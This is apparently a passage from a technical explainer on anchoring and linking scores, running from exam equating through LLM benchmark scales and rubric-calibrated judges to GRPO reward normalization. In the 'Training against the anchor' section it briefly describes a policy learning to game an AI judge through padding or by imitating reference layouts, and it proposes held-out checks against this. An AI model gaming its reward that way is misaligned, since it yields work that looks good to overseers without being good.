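Benton and Carroll found that a longer anchor helps more when the groups differ more. One of their methods, an equipercentile method related to Tucker's, had a median error of 6.5% of the marks when the groups differed most, 2,000 candidates took each form and 18% of each form was common. Raising the common share to 40% cut the error to 3.3%. With random groups the error was only about 0.5%, and a longer anchor hardly changed it. Adding candidates helped less than adding anchor items, since going from 50 candidates to 2,000 with the short anchor reduced the error only from 8.1% to 6.5%. A method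 based on the Rasch model was much less sensitive to all these conditions. The forms had fewer than 21 questions on average, so even a 40% anchor contained only about eight. The study therefore supports longer anchors in general but doesn't show whether 20 items is the right minimum.

Part of the error comes from the choice of anchor items. Michaelides (2013), in another abstract from NCME's collection, notes that equally suitable anchors give different conversions even when the number of candidates is huge. Suppose the apparent shift in difficulty between two groups varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average over 5 randomly chosen items then has a standard error of 0.13, and over 20 items 0.07. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in one person's score, but Michaelides found that it can become the main source of error in the mean of a large group.

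Even a long anchor can cover the wrong content. Suppose a test is half algebra and half geometry, but the anchor contains only algebra. If group Q is better than P at algebra but not at geometry, the anchor exaggerates Q's general ability. The board then concludes that Q's form was harder than it was, and converts P's scores to values that are too low.

Kim and Walker (2012) found a problem of this kind in a test with both multiple-choice and written questions. When the anchor contained only multiple-choice questions, the separate conversions for men and women differed noticeably from the conversion for all candidates over a range of scores that included pass marks. Some low-scoring candidates would have passed under one conversion and failed under another. An anchor with both types of question gave more consistent conversions.

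### Items that don't work the same way for everyone

An item shows *differential item functioning* if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. For example, an arithmetic question about baseball averages may be easier for people who know the sport. A lower success rate in one group isn't enough to show differential item functioning, since that group may be weaker at arithmetic.

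Small distortions of the anchor have large effects on the converted scores. Suppose a few such questions raised Q's mean on the anchor in the worked example from 11.5 to 12. Without them, a 60 on X would have become 54 + 4 × (12 − 11.5) = 56 instead of 54. The half-point rise on the anchor lowers the converted score of everyone who took form X by 2 points.

To find these items, a board can check whether people who have the same total score but come from different groups do equally well on each question. It can then drop suspect items from the anchor. Moses recommends such screening for internal anchors, but it only detects items that behave differently from the rest of the test. If all the items favor one group by the same amount, the board will mistake that advantage for a difference in ability.

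Leaked anchor items cause a similar error. Anchor items have usually appeared in an earlier exam, so some new candidates may know them. If P is the new group and leaked items raise its mean on an external anchor from 10 to 10.5, a 60 on X becomes 12.5 on the anchor and 56 on Y. Everyone who took form X gains 2 points, including people who never saw the leaked items. There is some evidence that earlier exposure matters. In a second 2012 study of a licensing exam, Kim and Walker found almost the same conversion for first-time candidates and for repeaters as a whole, but the conversions differed substantially when they divided the repeaters by the form they had taken before.

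Candidates may also put less effort into an external anchor if they recognize it as a section that doesn't count, so Moses advises boards to disguise it and to exclude people whose anchor scores don't fit the rest of their results. Items in an internal anchor should appear at similar positions in both forms, because a question may be harder at the end of an exam than at the start.

An item's difficulty can also *drift* over the years, for instance when schools start to teach a topic earlier. Drift in opposite directions doesn't necessarily cancel. Suppose the easy items in an anchor become easier and the hard ones harder, so that the anchor's mean difficulty stays the same but the standard deviation of its difficulties rises from 1.0 to 1.1. The mean/sigma method's estimate of the unit will then be off by about 10%. In simulations by Han, Wells and Sireci (2012), drift in several directions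 changed candidates' scores and grades under some conditions, and the size of the effect depended on the linking method.

### Errors that build up along a chain

Exam boards usually link a new form to a recent one, which they had linked to an earlier one, rather than directly to the first. Each link adds some error. Independent random errors partly cancel, as in a chain of comparisons between prompts, but a constant bias adds up in full. A bias of 0.2 points per link produces an error of 5 points after 25 links.

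Moses cites a 1975 study by Modu and Stern, which found that the SAT's verbal and mathematics scales both drifted between 1963 and 1973. Frequent testing makes drift worse because a board needs more forms and has fewer candidates for each link. Kang and colleagues found that errors grew with the number of linking steps.

One remedy is to link each new form to several old ones, as the SAT did from 1994 to 2016, when it used four. Averaging four links with independent errors halves the standard error, and the board can spot a problem when one link differs from the other three. Averaging would not remove a bias common to all four. To check for one, a board can give an old form again, equate it as if it were new and compare the result with more recent forms, as researchers did with the SAT in 2012.

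## Anchors for reward scores: shared models, criteria and reference responses

To link reward scores the way exam scores are linked, the developer has to choose what counts as a test-taker and what counts as an item, and this choice determines the scale. If models are the test-takers and prompts are the items, linking gives each model an ability and each prompt a difficulty, which produces a difficulty-adjusted scale. If responses are the test-takers and criteria such as "answers the question" are the items, a response scores higher by meeting more criteria, however hard its prompt was. This produces an absolute-quality scale, provided that the criteria mean the same thing on every prompt.

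Suppose a model writes a proof with one gap for a theorem that most models can't begin to prove. On the ability scale, this is strong evidence that the model is capable. But the proof fails the criterion "has no gaps", so it scores lower on the quality scale than a complete proof of an easy theorem.

### Models that take several tests

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, linked test questions through the models that had answered them. They used public records of thousands of models on five benchmarks and fitted a three-parameter model, which adds a guessing floor c to the two-parameter model:

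P_i(θ) = c_i + (1 − c_i) σ(a_i(θ − b_i)).

With a floor of 0.25, even a very weak model answers a quarter of such questions correctly.

Li and colleagues divided each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 questions and analyzed each subset separately, because fitting all the questions together would have taken too much computation. HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 5,600 usable questions, became 50 subsets, each with its own zero point and unit. Since all 3,467 models had answered every question, they could treat the models as common persons and match the mean and spread of their abilities across subsets. A fixed model, unlike a person, doesn't get tired or learn from practice while answering 5,600 questions.

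Once all the questions are on one scale, different models can answer different questions and still get comparable results. Li and colleagues built an adaptive test that estimates a model's ability after each answer, then picks one of the five most informative remaining questions. On HellaSwag, the test used 41 questions on average and had a mean error of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for a random set of 100 questions. Most models lie between −3 and 3 on this scale. The scale also adjusts for difficulty. Two models answered 83.3% of the questions in another benchmark correctly, but one had an ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the first had solved more of the hard questions.

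Epoch AI, a research group, links whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models took tests in common with both. The scale has the usual free offset and unit, which Ho and colleagues fixed by giving one old benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

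The current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI now fixes the scale with two models, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its documentation compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty but different slopes:

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
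| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A 59% on WeirdML therefore represents the same capability as a 72% on ARC-AGI, while a 39% represents the same as a 25%.

Common items can also link the old and new versions of a leaderboard that replaces some of its tests. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes holding the parameters of the shared tasks constant, so that abilities from both versions are on one scale.

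A developer could link rewards in a similar way by having a fixed panel of models answer every prompt. Suppose three models have mean rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on coding prompts, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on essays. Matching the means and standard deviations gives

essay reward = 0.7 + 0.5 × (coding reward − 0.5),

so a 0.6 on code corresponds to 0.75 on essays. But the panel can't show whether essays score higher because the judge is lenient or because the models write better essays than programs. The link removes both differences, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's centering did, so it suits comparisons of models but not filtering by quality.

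### When the shared models mislead

Using shared models to link two tests requires each model to be equally able on both, which specialists are not. For example, a fourth model, trained for code, might join the panel with mean rewards of 0.9 on code and 0.6 on essays. A reward of 0.6 on code would then correspond to 0.675 on essays instead of 0.75.

Ho and colleagues found signs of such specialization. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. The conversion between these two benchmarks therefore depends on which developers' models are in the data. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low score on the index even if it is very capable in its field.

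Reward models are also better at some kinds of task than others. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models, including six reward models, on almost 21,000 questions. The reward models generally did better than their own average on benchmarks of human preference and worse on factual multiple-choice questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability. If a reward model is 0.3 standard deviations above its average on preferences and 0.3 below it on facts, linking the two scales through that model alone will give an error of 0.6.

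Li and colleagues tested how well their question parameters carried over to new models on ARC, a science benchmark. When they left all 321 models in the Mixtral family out of the calibration, the mean error in estimated ability was 0.091, compared with 0.084 for a random split. When they calibrated on models from before May 2024 and tested on later ones, the error rose to 0.126. So old parameters can remain useful for a while, but they become measurably less accurate for newer models.

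A new model may also be too strong for the anchor. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds an anchor from questions on which at least one reference model succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time. A much stronger model passes nearly all of them, so the anchor can place it above the range but can't measure how far above. The method then generates harder questions and adds them to the scale. In reinforcement learning, a policy could outgrow its reference panel in the same way.

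In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and estimated each problem's difficulty and discrimination separately for each language. The rank correlation between two languages averaged 0.50 for difficulty, which acts as an offset, but only about 0.10 for discrimination, which acts as a unit. Estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well within each language, so chance error doesn't explain the low correlation for discrimination.

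Problem difficulty also carried over unevenly between languages, with a correlation of 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Dhar and colleagues traced this to particular problems that became harder or easier in translation, so checking each anchor item separately should work better than accepting or rejecting a whole language.

### Criteria that every response has to meet

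The most direct attempt at an absolute scale comes from search. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) aimed to score documents by their relevance to a query so that scores are comparable between queries. Here, a query corresponds to a prompt and a document to a response.

Their method first ranks the documents for each query in a tournament. An AI judge reads 10 of a query's 150 candidate documents at a time and scores each from −5 to 5. The method keeps only the score differences within each group of ten and turns them into preference probabilities. After 216 calls to the judge per query on the main datasets, it fits a Bradley–Terry score θ_i to each document. These scores rank a query's documents finely, but their offset and unit differ from query to query.

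The judge then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document. The table shows each question's difficulty and discrimination on NanoBEIR, a collection of 13 search datasets.

| Criterion | Difficulty β | Discrimination γ |
|---|---|---|
| The topic clearly matches the query | −2.57 | 1.17 |
| It contains specific, useful information | −2.00 | 1.05 |
| It discusses the exact thing that the query names | −0.25 | 0.94 |
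| It answers the main question directly | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| It treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 0.69 |

The documents are the test-takers here, and the criteria are anchor items that all queries share. The probability that document i meets criterion c on query j is

P = σ(γ_c(τ_j θ_i + α_j − β_c)).

A criterion's parameters γ_c and β_c are the same for every query, while each query has its own offset α_j and unit τ_j. The calibrated score is τ_j θ_i + α_j. To fix the common scale, Schmidt and colleagues constrain the difficulties to average 0 and the discriminations to sum to 5.

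A tournament score alone can't distinguish a good answer from the best of a poor selection. Suppose the best documents for two queries both have a tournament score of 4. The first query has a unit of 2 and an offset of −5, so its document gets a calibrated score of 3, which means a 93% chance of answering the question directly. The second query has a unit of 1 and the same offset, so its document gets −1, which means a 12% chance of answering the question but an 86% chance of being on topic.

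The unit τ_j is always positive, so calibration never changes the order of the documents for a query. It keeps the fine distinctions from the tournament, but it can't correct a wrong order.

On NanoBEIR, the units ranged from 0.86 at the 5th percentile to 2.72 at the 95th, about a threefold spread. The same gap in tournament scores can therefore represent about three times as much relevance on one query as on another. Some of this spread is estimation error, but it still supports the earlier doubt about whether gaps learned from comparisons within a prompt mean the same thing everywhere.

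### How well the criteria work

Schmidt and colleagues compared the scores with grades from 46 people who didn't know how the method had scored the documents. Across 292 queries, the correlation between a query's mean score and its mean human grade was 0.538 for the tournament scores and 0.795 after calibration. Calibration didn't change the order of documents within each query, so the improvement must come from better offsets and units.

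They also pooled all the graded documents in each of three collections and compared calibration with centering each query's scores and dividing them by their standard deviation. The table shows the correlation with human grades.

| Score | NanoBEIR | BRIGHT | ViDoRe v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tournament score | 0.641 | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| Standardized within each query | 0.515 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Calibrated with the criteria | 0.830 | 0.753 | 0.760 |

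Standardizing made the scores less comparable in all three collections. The raw scores were already centered, so the damage came from dividing by the spread. One likely reason is that scores spread out more when a query has some clearly relevant documents, and the division removes this sign of quality.

The human test favors the method somewhat, because the graders' questions resembled four of the five criteria. A more independent test used passages that assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, had graded years earlier under their own guidelines. On these passages, calibration raised the correlation by only 0.031 for the 2019 queries, which is within the margin of error, and by 0.054 for the 2020 queries. The large gains on the other datasets may therefore partly reflect the similar wording of the graders' questions and the criteria.

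The five answers alone would have been a coarser measure. If every document that meets a hard criterion also meets the easier ones, and the judge answers each question once, there are only six possible results, so at least 25 of 150 documents would share the same result. Repeating the questions reduces the ties, but three other AI judges still preferred the full method's top ten to the top ten from the criteria alone on 81% to 99% of the queries where they had a preference.

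### From search to reinforcement learning

Schmidt and colleagues suggest that their method could calibrate AI verifiers and supply rewards for reinforcement learning, but they tested neither. One obstacle is that reinforcement learning may provide too little data per prompt. On NanoBEIR, the judge gave about 5,000 yes-or-no answers per query. If a policy writes eight responses to a prompt and the judge checks each response once against five criteria, the method has only 40 answers from which to estimate an offset and a unit.

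The responses may also be too similar. If all eight have nearly the same score, they can show roughly where the group lies but not how much one point of reward is worth, because estimating a slope requires scores that differ. The result would then depend largely on the method's prior assumptions, which favor units near 1. Using one unit for all prompts in a task family might be safer, but it would no longer correct for differences within the family.

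With a smaller judge and fewer comparisons, the method cost $3.72 per query on the NIST test. Using half of the judgments gave almost the same results for $1.87. This is cheap for a fixed test collection because the scores can be reused, but a policy in training produces new responses at every step. In the published method, new documents need new judgments and a new fit, which can shift the earlier scores.

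Criteria are harder to choose outside search. "Answers the main question directly" suits a factual question and a coding problem, but not a birthday poem. "Follows every explicit instruction" applies to all three, but it leaves out much of what makes a poem good. Linking scores for poems and proofs would require several criteria that matter for both, and nobody has shown that such a set captures enough of their quality. The search criteria also measure only how relevant a document appears to be, so a confident wrong answer can meet all five of them.

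### When a judge applies the criteria unevenly

Even with suitable criteria, the scale depends on whether the judge applies them the same way everywhere. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) examined this by comparing 11,143 human annotators with nine language models on ten items that measure how hateful a social-media comment is. The items range from negative sentiment to calls for genocide. The paper's statistical model predicts a rating from the comment's hatefulness, the item's difficulty, the rater's severity and the threshold for each answer level. A more severe rater needs more evidence before choosing a more hateful answer.

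Separate fits to the human and the model ratings produced two scales with different zero points. To compare them, Sachdeva and Boudol used the Sentiment item as a single anchor and added the constant

Δ = LLM difficulty of Sentiment − human difficulty of Sentiment

to all the human difficulties. After this shift, Sentiment has the same difficulty on both scales. One anchor is enough to fix an offset, but it can't correct a difference in unit. It also can't reveal a problem with the anchor itself. If the models read the Sentiment question unusually broadly, the shift would carry that difference over to the other nine items.

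The remaining differences were too irregular for a linear conversion to remove. The milder items had similar spacing on both scales, but Dehumanize, Violence and Genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. Two items also changed rank. The overall Hate Speech item was relatively easier for the models to endorse than for people, and Dehumanize was relatively harder. Adding an offset or multiplying by a positive unit cannot change the order of two items, so the models must have interpreted some of the questions differently. The two scales still ordered the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916, so a similar ordering of responses is weak evidence that a human scale's criteria keep their meaning when an AI judge applies them.

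Sachdeva and Boudol also estimated how much each model's severity changed with the group a comment targeted, and 82 of the 126 differences were statistically significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted.

If a judge is stricter on code than on essays by the same amount for all five criteria, calibration will lower the offset of every coding prompt as though the programs were worse. The developer can't detect this error from the data alone, just as exam data can't be used to detect bias when all the anchor items favor one group. The developer needs outside evidence, such as human experts' checks of the judge's answers in both fields.

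If the judge is stricter on only one criterion, a developer can detect the problem in the data, because that criterion's position changes relative to the others. Schmidt and colleagues' results contain such a change. With the same judge, discussing the exact thing the query names was 2.32 points harder than being on topic in NanoBEIR, but 3.92 points harder in BRIGHT, whose queries require more reasoning. This is probably because a document can help with a reasoning problem without naming the thing in question. A developer could then drop the criterion as an anchor or let its difficulty vary by task family. Most of the scale may remain usable. When Schmidt and colleagues estimated the criteria's parameters without one of the NanoBEIR datasets, they still predicted the judge's answers on that dataset far better than average pass rates did.

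The order of the questions can also affect scores. Reversing the ten items made four of the nine models in *Rating the Raters* significantly more severe. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a higher answer level fell by almost half. Exam boards keep testing conditions constant for this reason, and a developer should use the same instructions and question order for all prompts.

### Responses of known quality

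Reference responses can supply an anchor without shared criteria. In *two-point anchoring*, the developer scores a weak and a strong response of known quality on every prompt. If their rewards are r_w and r_s and their qualities are q_w and q_s, a response with reward r has an estimated quality of

q = q_w + (q_s − q_w) × (r − r_w)/(r_s − r_w).

In the example of prompts A and B, let the worst and best responses be the references. Their rewards are 0.5 and 0.7 on both prompts, while their qualities are 0.7 and 0.9 on A and 0.1 and 0.5 on B. Interpolating linearly between them gives a response with a reward of 0.6 a quality of 0.8 on A and 0.3 on B, which are the true values. With only the worst response as a reference, we would have to assume how much quality changes per point of reward. If we assumed a ratio of 1 on both prompts, the best response on B would get a quality of 0.3 instead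 of 0.5.

The quality of the references is hard to determine. Experts could grade them against one standard, though they may be stricter in some fields than in others. If the developer instead assigns 0 to the weak reference and 1 to the strong one on every prompt, the response with a reward of 0.6 gets 0.5 on both A and B. The resulting scale is difficulty-adjusted, so 0.5 means halfway between a prompt's two references, however good or bad they are.

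Research on game-playing agents has long used a scale of this kind. An agent's *human-normalized score* is

(agent's score − random player's score)/(human's score − random player's score),

so random play counts as 0 and the human as 1. It makes games with very different point systems easier to compare, but its unit depends on how far the human outscores random play. Suppose a random player scores 10, a human 12 and an agent 20. The agent's normalized score is 5, mostly because the human was barely better than chance. An average over many games can then depend heavily on this one.

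Rewards have the same weakness when the two references score close together. If the gap is 0.2 and each reference score has an independent chance error of 0.05, the gap has an error of 0.07, about a third of its size. Scoring each reference 16 times and averaging would reduce the error to 9% of the gap. Averaging wouldn't help if a lenient set of unit tests passed both references. The gap would then be zero and the formula would fail, which would at least show the developer that these tests can't separate weak work from strong.

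Two references also can't show whether the relationship between quality and reward is curved. Suppose the references have qualities of 0.2 and 0.8 and rewards of 0.4 and 0.9, and the judge gives a response of quality 0.5 a reward of 0.8. The formula estimates its quality as 0.68. A third reference of medium quality would reveal the error. Estimates above the strong reference are even riskier, and a policy that improves during training will produce more and more responses in that range.

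Overlapping test results already link the scores on Epoch AI's scale, so its values of 130 and 150 only set the zero and unit. Two-point anchoring for rewards instead needs a separate pair of references for every prompt, or at least for every group of prompts that share an offset and a unit.

Having the judge imagine the references takes less work. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* instructs its tournament judge to picture a perfect document at 5 and an off-topic one at −5, then place each real document between them. The study doesn't show whether this makes scores comparable between queries, because the method keeps only the differences within each group of ten. The judge may also set a higher standard for a perfect answer on some prompts than on others.

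### Training against the anchor

Using the calibrated score as the reward creates another risk for anchors. Suppose a policy learns that naming every term in the prompt and adding long explanations gets more yes verdicts from the judge. If this works better on essays than on code, the offsets of the essay prompts rise, and a filter will keep padded essays over better programs. Leaked anchor items distort exams similarly. Fixing the criteria's difficulties before training wouldn't prevent this, because the policy changes the answers, not the difficulties.

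Schmidt and colleagues advise testing models trained on their scores with other labels, because testing with the same scores would favor what the models were trained to produce. Land and Bikel found another reason for caution when they looked for benchmark questions with wrong recorded answers. They checked whether stronger models were less likely to give the recorded answer. According to a panel of strong models, 95% of the 200 questions this method ranked as most suspicious were mislabeled. One leading reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the detected wrong answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. The questions may have been in its training data, or its developers may have optimized it too closely for these benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell which, but either way, a link that used these questions as anchors would overestimate the model.

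Reference responses are vulnerable in a different way, because a policy can learn to imitate whatever makes the judge prefer the strong reference, such as its layout, without matching its substance. Fixed models are safer anchors because training the policy doesn't change their responses, though the policy may still learn to exploit the judge.

A developer can check for this by keeping some criteria and references out of the reward. If the policy improves on the training criteria but not on related held-out ones, the anchor has probably lost its meaning. The comparison of state tests with NAEP used the same principle.

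## What per-prompt normalization does to the policy gradient

Score offsets between prompts can spoil a filter that pools responses across prompts. In reinforcement learning these offsets mostly cancel out, but differences in unit and shape remain. Many training methods apply *per-prompt normalization*, which centers each prompt's scores at zero and divides them by their standard deviation. Only the division changes the training objective, and researchers disagree about whether it helps.

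### Offset, unit and shape in training

Training usually aims to maximize the average reward over a set of prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, describe how to estimate the gradient of this average, the *policy gradient*. Written as a sum over responses, it is

g = E_x [ Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ],

where E_x is the average over prompts, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and ∇log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. Nobody can add up all possible responses, so the algorithm samples a few per prompt and averages r ∇log π over them.

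Adding an offset c(x) to every score on a prompt adds c(x) Σ_y π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) to that prompt's gradient. Since π ∇log π equals ∇π, this sum is the gradient of the total probability of all responses. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the offset leaves the prompt's gradient unchanged.

However, the offset cancels only on average. Suppose a policy has two equally likely responses to a prompt and one parameter, for which ∇log π is 0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. With rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, a single sample gives a gradient estimate of 0.35 or −0.25. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.30. Adding 5 to both rewards changes the estimates to 2.85 and −2.75. The mean is still 0.05, but the standard deviation is 2.80, so the same precision requires about 87 times as many samples.

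Subtracting a baseline solves this problem. With a baseline of 0.6, both samples in the example give 0.05. Gong and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, the baseline that minimizes variance is the policy's mean reward on the prompt. With a good baseline, an arbitrary offset therefore does little harm in training.

The unit does affect the gradient, because if the reward on a prompt is quality divided by the unit, that prompt's gradient is divided by the unit too. In the example of prompts A and B, one point of reward represents twice as much quality on B as on A. Suppose a change to the policy raises quality by 0.10 on A and lowers it by 0.15 on B. The reward rises by 0.10 on A and falls by only 0.075 on B, so training favors the change even though it lowers average quality. This happens because the prompts share parameters. If each prompt had its own parameters, the unit would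 only change how fast the policy improved on that prompt.

A distortion in shape can change what training favors within a single prompt. Suppose a cautious style of answer always has a quality of 0.5, while an ambitious style has a quality of 0.9 or 0.2 with equal probability, for a higher average of 0.55. If the reward is the square root of quality, the cautious style gets 0.71 and the ambitious one averages 0.70, so training favors caution. With a checker that passes only answers above 0.8, the cautious style gets 0 and the ambitious one averages 0.5. The square root preserves the ranking of the answers, but the policy can't predict how well an ambitious answer will turn out, so it learns the style with the higher average reward.

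### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the training objective with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model as

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each prompt, the policy that maximizes this objective is

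π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An offset multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so it cancels here too.

With a KL penalty of strength β, a prompt's reward unit determines how far the policy may move on that prompt. Suppose two responses start with equal probability, their rewards differ by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The best policy then gives the better response a probability of 88%. If the unit were half as large, the same difference in quality would become a reward gap of 0.4, and the probability would rise to 98%. Halving a prompt's unit therefore has the same effect as halving β for that prompt. Liu and colleagues note that training reasoning models typically relies on automatic checkers, which makes it possible to drop the penalty. Without the penalty, the unit affects only how much each prompt counts relative to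 the others.

Clipping replaces any reward beyond a limit with the limit itself, which can stop the offset from canceling. *REINFORCE++* (2025) uses reward clipping, among other measures, to stabilize training. Suppose the limit is 1 and two responses have rewards of 0.7 and 0.5. After clipping, an offset of 0.4 turns these into 1.0 and 0.9, which halves the gap. An offset of 0.6 turns both into 1, so their difference no longer affects the policy's training. Centering the rewards before clipping them avoids this.

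### Centering and dividing

Some older methods, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), train a second network to predict the mean reward on each prompt, which takes a lot of computation. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no second network. It samples a group of G responses to each prompt and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − m)/σ,

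where m is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

Subtracting m is almost the same as using a *leave-one-out baseline*, the mean reward b_i of the other G − 1 responses. Because the rewards add up to r_i + (G − 1)b_i,

r_i − m = (G − 1)/G × (r_i − b_i).

With G responses per prompt, a response's centered reward is (G − 1)/G times its leave-one-out advantage. For example, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first response has a centered reward of 0.75 and a leave-one-out advantage of 1. A leave-one-out baseline doesn't depend on the response it applies to, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Centering therefore multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G. This factor is the same for every prompt, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates for it, so only the division by σ changes the objective.

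Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the reward's unit as well as its offset. The rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 on both prompt A and prompt B become advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Normalizing the true qualities of the responses would also give the same advantages on both prompts, although the qualities are twice as far apart on B. So the division removes an arbitrary difference in unit, but it would also remove a real difference in how much the responses vary in quality.

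Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, uses this property to explain why training still works with a faulty checker. If a checker reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, right answers score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the errors add an offset and shrink the gap between right and wrong to 0.8. Training with this checker kept 91% of the usual gain in one run and 106% in another, while using it to choose the best of 32 answers kept only 57% of the gain possible from selection. Hou argues that normalization removes the offset and the shrinkage exactly, but this overlooks the variance that the random errors add. If a policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, the errors raise the standard deviation of its scores from 0.22 to 0.35, and the normalized gradient falls by half.

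The proof that centering is harmless also assumes that a response's reward doesn't depend on the rest of its group. Some developers break this assumption by giving responses a bonus for differing from each other. A judge that grades each response relative to the others would also break it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that centering changes the objective in such cases. In a group of two, both responses get the same bonus for differing, so centering removes it completely. They trained a model to reproduce the distribution of people's answers to opinion questions, using two responses per prompt. Centered rewards raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while a corrected method lowered it to 0.08.

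### The objective for right-or-wrong rewards

If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy's mean reward on a prompt is its probability of success, p, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The gradient without the division is ∇p. In a very large group, dividing by the standard deviation turns it into

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p),

because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts instead of the average of p. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, established this view of GRPO as ordinary training on a substitute objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, published a similar derivation the same month. The result leaves out the KL penalty and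 GRPO's limits on how far response probabilities can change in one round.

| Success rate p | Weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) | Objective 2 arcsin √p | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 0.45 | 4.36 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.57 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.69 | 0.23 | −4.36 |

The weight is the rate at which the objective increases with the success rate. Raising the success rate from 5% to 10%, or from 90% to 95%, increases the objective by 0.19, while raising it from 50% to 55% increases it by 0.10. The division therefore emphasizes very easy prompts as much as very hard ones.

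Statisticians have long used the arcsine function to make the chance error in an observed success rate nearly independent of the true rate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out this connection but leave open whether it makes training more stable. Davis and Recht note that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation changes the objective to approximately the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which puts even more weight on success rates near 0 and 1.

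### What a single group contributes

Real groups are small, often with only 8 or 16 responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the exact update from one group of any size. Suppose k of the G answers are right. Let v₊ be the average of ∇log π over the right answers and v₋ the average over the wrong ones. The standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G, and the advantage is (G − k)/(Gσ) for a right answer and −k/(Gσ) for a wrong one. Averaging the advantages times ∇log π over the group gives

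k(G − k)/(G²σ) × (v₊ − v₋) = σ(v₊ − v₋).

The difference v₊ − v₋ points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and σ determines how far the policy moves in that direction. We can use the formula to compare GRPO with two variants. *Dr. GRPO*, short for "GRPO Done Right", is Liu and colleagues' version without the division. *DAPO*, another 2025 method, discards every group in which the answers are all right or all wrong, and samples more to replace them. The last two columns show the factor that multiplies v₊ − v₋ in a group of eight.

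| Method | Treatment of σ | 4 right, 4 wrong | 7 right, 1 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | divides by σ | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | doesn't divide | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| DAPO | divides by σ, replaces groups with σ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Under GRPO, the single odd answer in a 7–1 group gets a large advantage, about 2.65 in size, but the group as a whole still has a smaller factor than an evenly split one. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the 7–1 group's factor from 44% to 66% of the evenly split group's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, is therefore partly wrong to describe nearly unanimous groups as having the strongest influence.

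Small groups also weaken the emphasis on prompts with very low or very high success rates. Under the large-group formula, an improvement at a success rate of 5% has 2.3 times the weight of one at 50%. With groups of eight, Bay and Yearick's exact formula gives weights of 2.47 at 5% and 1.86 at 50%, a ratio of only 1.33. The ratio shrinks because most groups at a 5% success rate contain no right answer and so contribute nothing to the gradient. Getting within 5% of the large-group gradient takes 11 responses for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 69 for one with a 5% rate.

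### Silent groups

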